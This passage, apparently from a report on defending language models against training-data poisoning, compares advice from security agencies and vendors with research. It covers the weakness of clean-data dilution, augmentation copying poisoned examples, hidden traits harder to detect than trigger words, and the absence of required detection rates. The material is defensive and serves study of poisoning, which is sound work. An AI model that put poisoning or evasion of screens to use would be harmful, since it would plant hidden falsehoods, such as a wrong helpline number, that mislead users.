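The advice and the research conflict most seriously over adding clean data. The NSA guide recommends it to "outnumber" a few poisoned examples so that the model "forgets" them, and OWASP gives the same advice. But Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data hardly reduced an attack's success, and Clarke and colleagues found cases where it made a hidden trait appear.

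The two recommendations shouldn't count as independent support for the idea. Several sentences are almost identical in both documents, so they were probably copied from one to the other or taken from a common source. Neither document cites a measurement of how much clean data is enough.

Both documents suggest producing the extra data by making small variations of existing examples. A firm that does this should screen the originals first, because variations of poisoned examples could also be poisoned. If 50 of its 10,000 examples are poisoned, making one variation of each example could leave it with 100 poisoned examples out of 20,000. The share would still be 0.5 per cent, but the number, which matters more, would have doubled.

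The NSA guide recommends removing suspicious examples before training, whereas OWASP recommends investigating moderately unusual ones, because they may reveal who is attacking or which part of the process is weak. The appliance firm's quarantine follows OWASP's recommendation.

Advice on test data differs too. OpenAI recommends setting aside part of the training dataset for testing, while AWS recommends using the same test data for every version. The NSA guide advises against any overlap between training and test data, but avoiding overlap alone wouldn't keep the false helpline number out of the test answers, since two different answers about kettles can contain the same wrong number.

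ETSI tells operators to look for both sudden and gradual changes in behaviour. That is safer than relying on the NSA guide's rule that gradual change usually means harmless drift.

### No required detection rate

None of these sources sets a minimum recall or maximum false positive rate for a screen, a limit on how many poisoned examples may remain, or a number of examples that a person must read. An organisation could therefore run a screen that misses almost every poisoned example and still claim to have sanitized its data.

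A single required detection rate would be hard to define, because recall depends on the kind of poison. Draganov and colleagues' LLM judge, for example, did far better at detecting a visible trigger word than a hidden preference, so a supplier that had to reach 90 per cent could choose the easier kind for its test.

A larger test also gives a more precise estimate of recall. If a labelling vendor plants 50 poisoned examples in its own data and its screen catches 45, the measured recall is 90 per cent, but a screen with a true recall of 80 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of doing at least as well. If the vendor plants 500 examples and the screen catches 450, the true recall for that kind of poison is very probably at least 87 per cent.

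Even before a standard exists, a buyer can require a vendor to report what kind of poison it tested for and how large the test was. The appliance firm could also supply its own test examples, including some polite answers with a false phone number, so that the vendor can't test only with poison its screen already catches.
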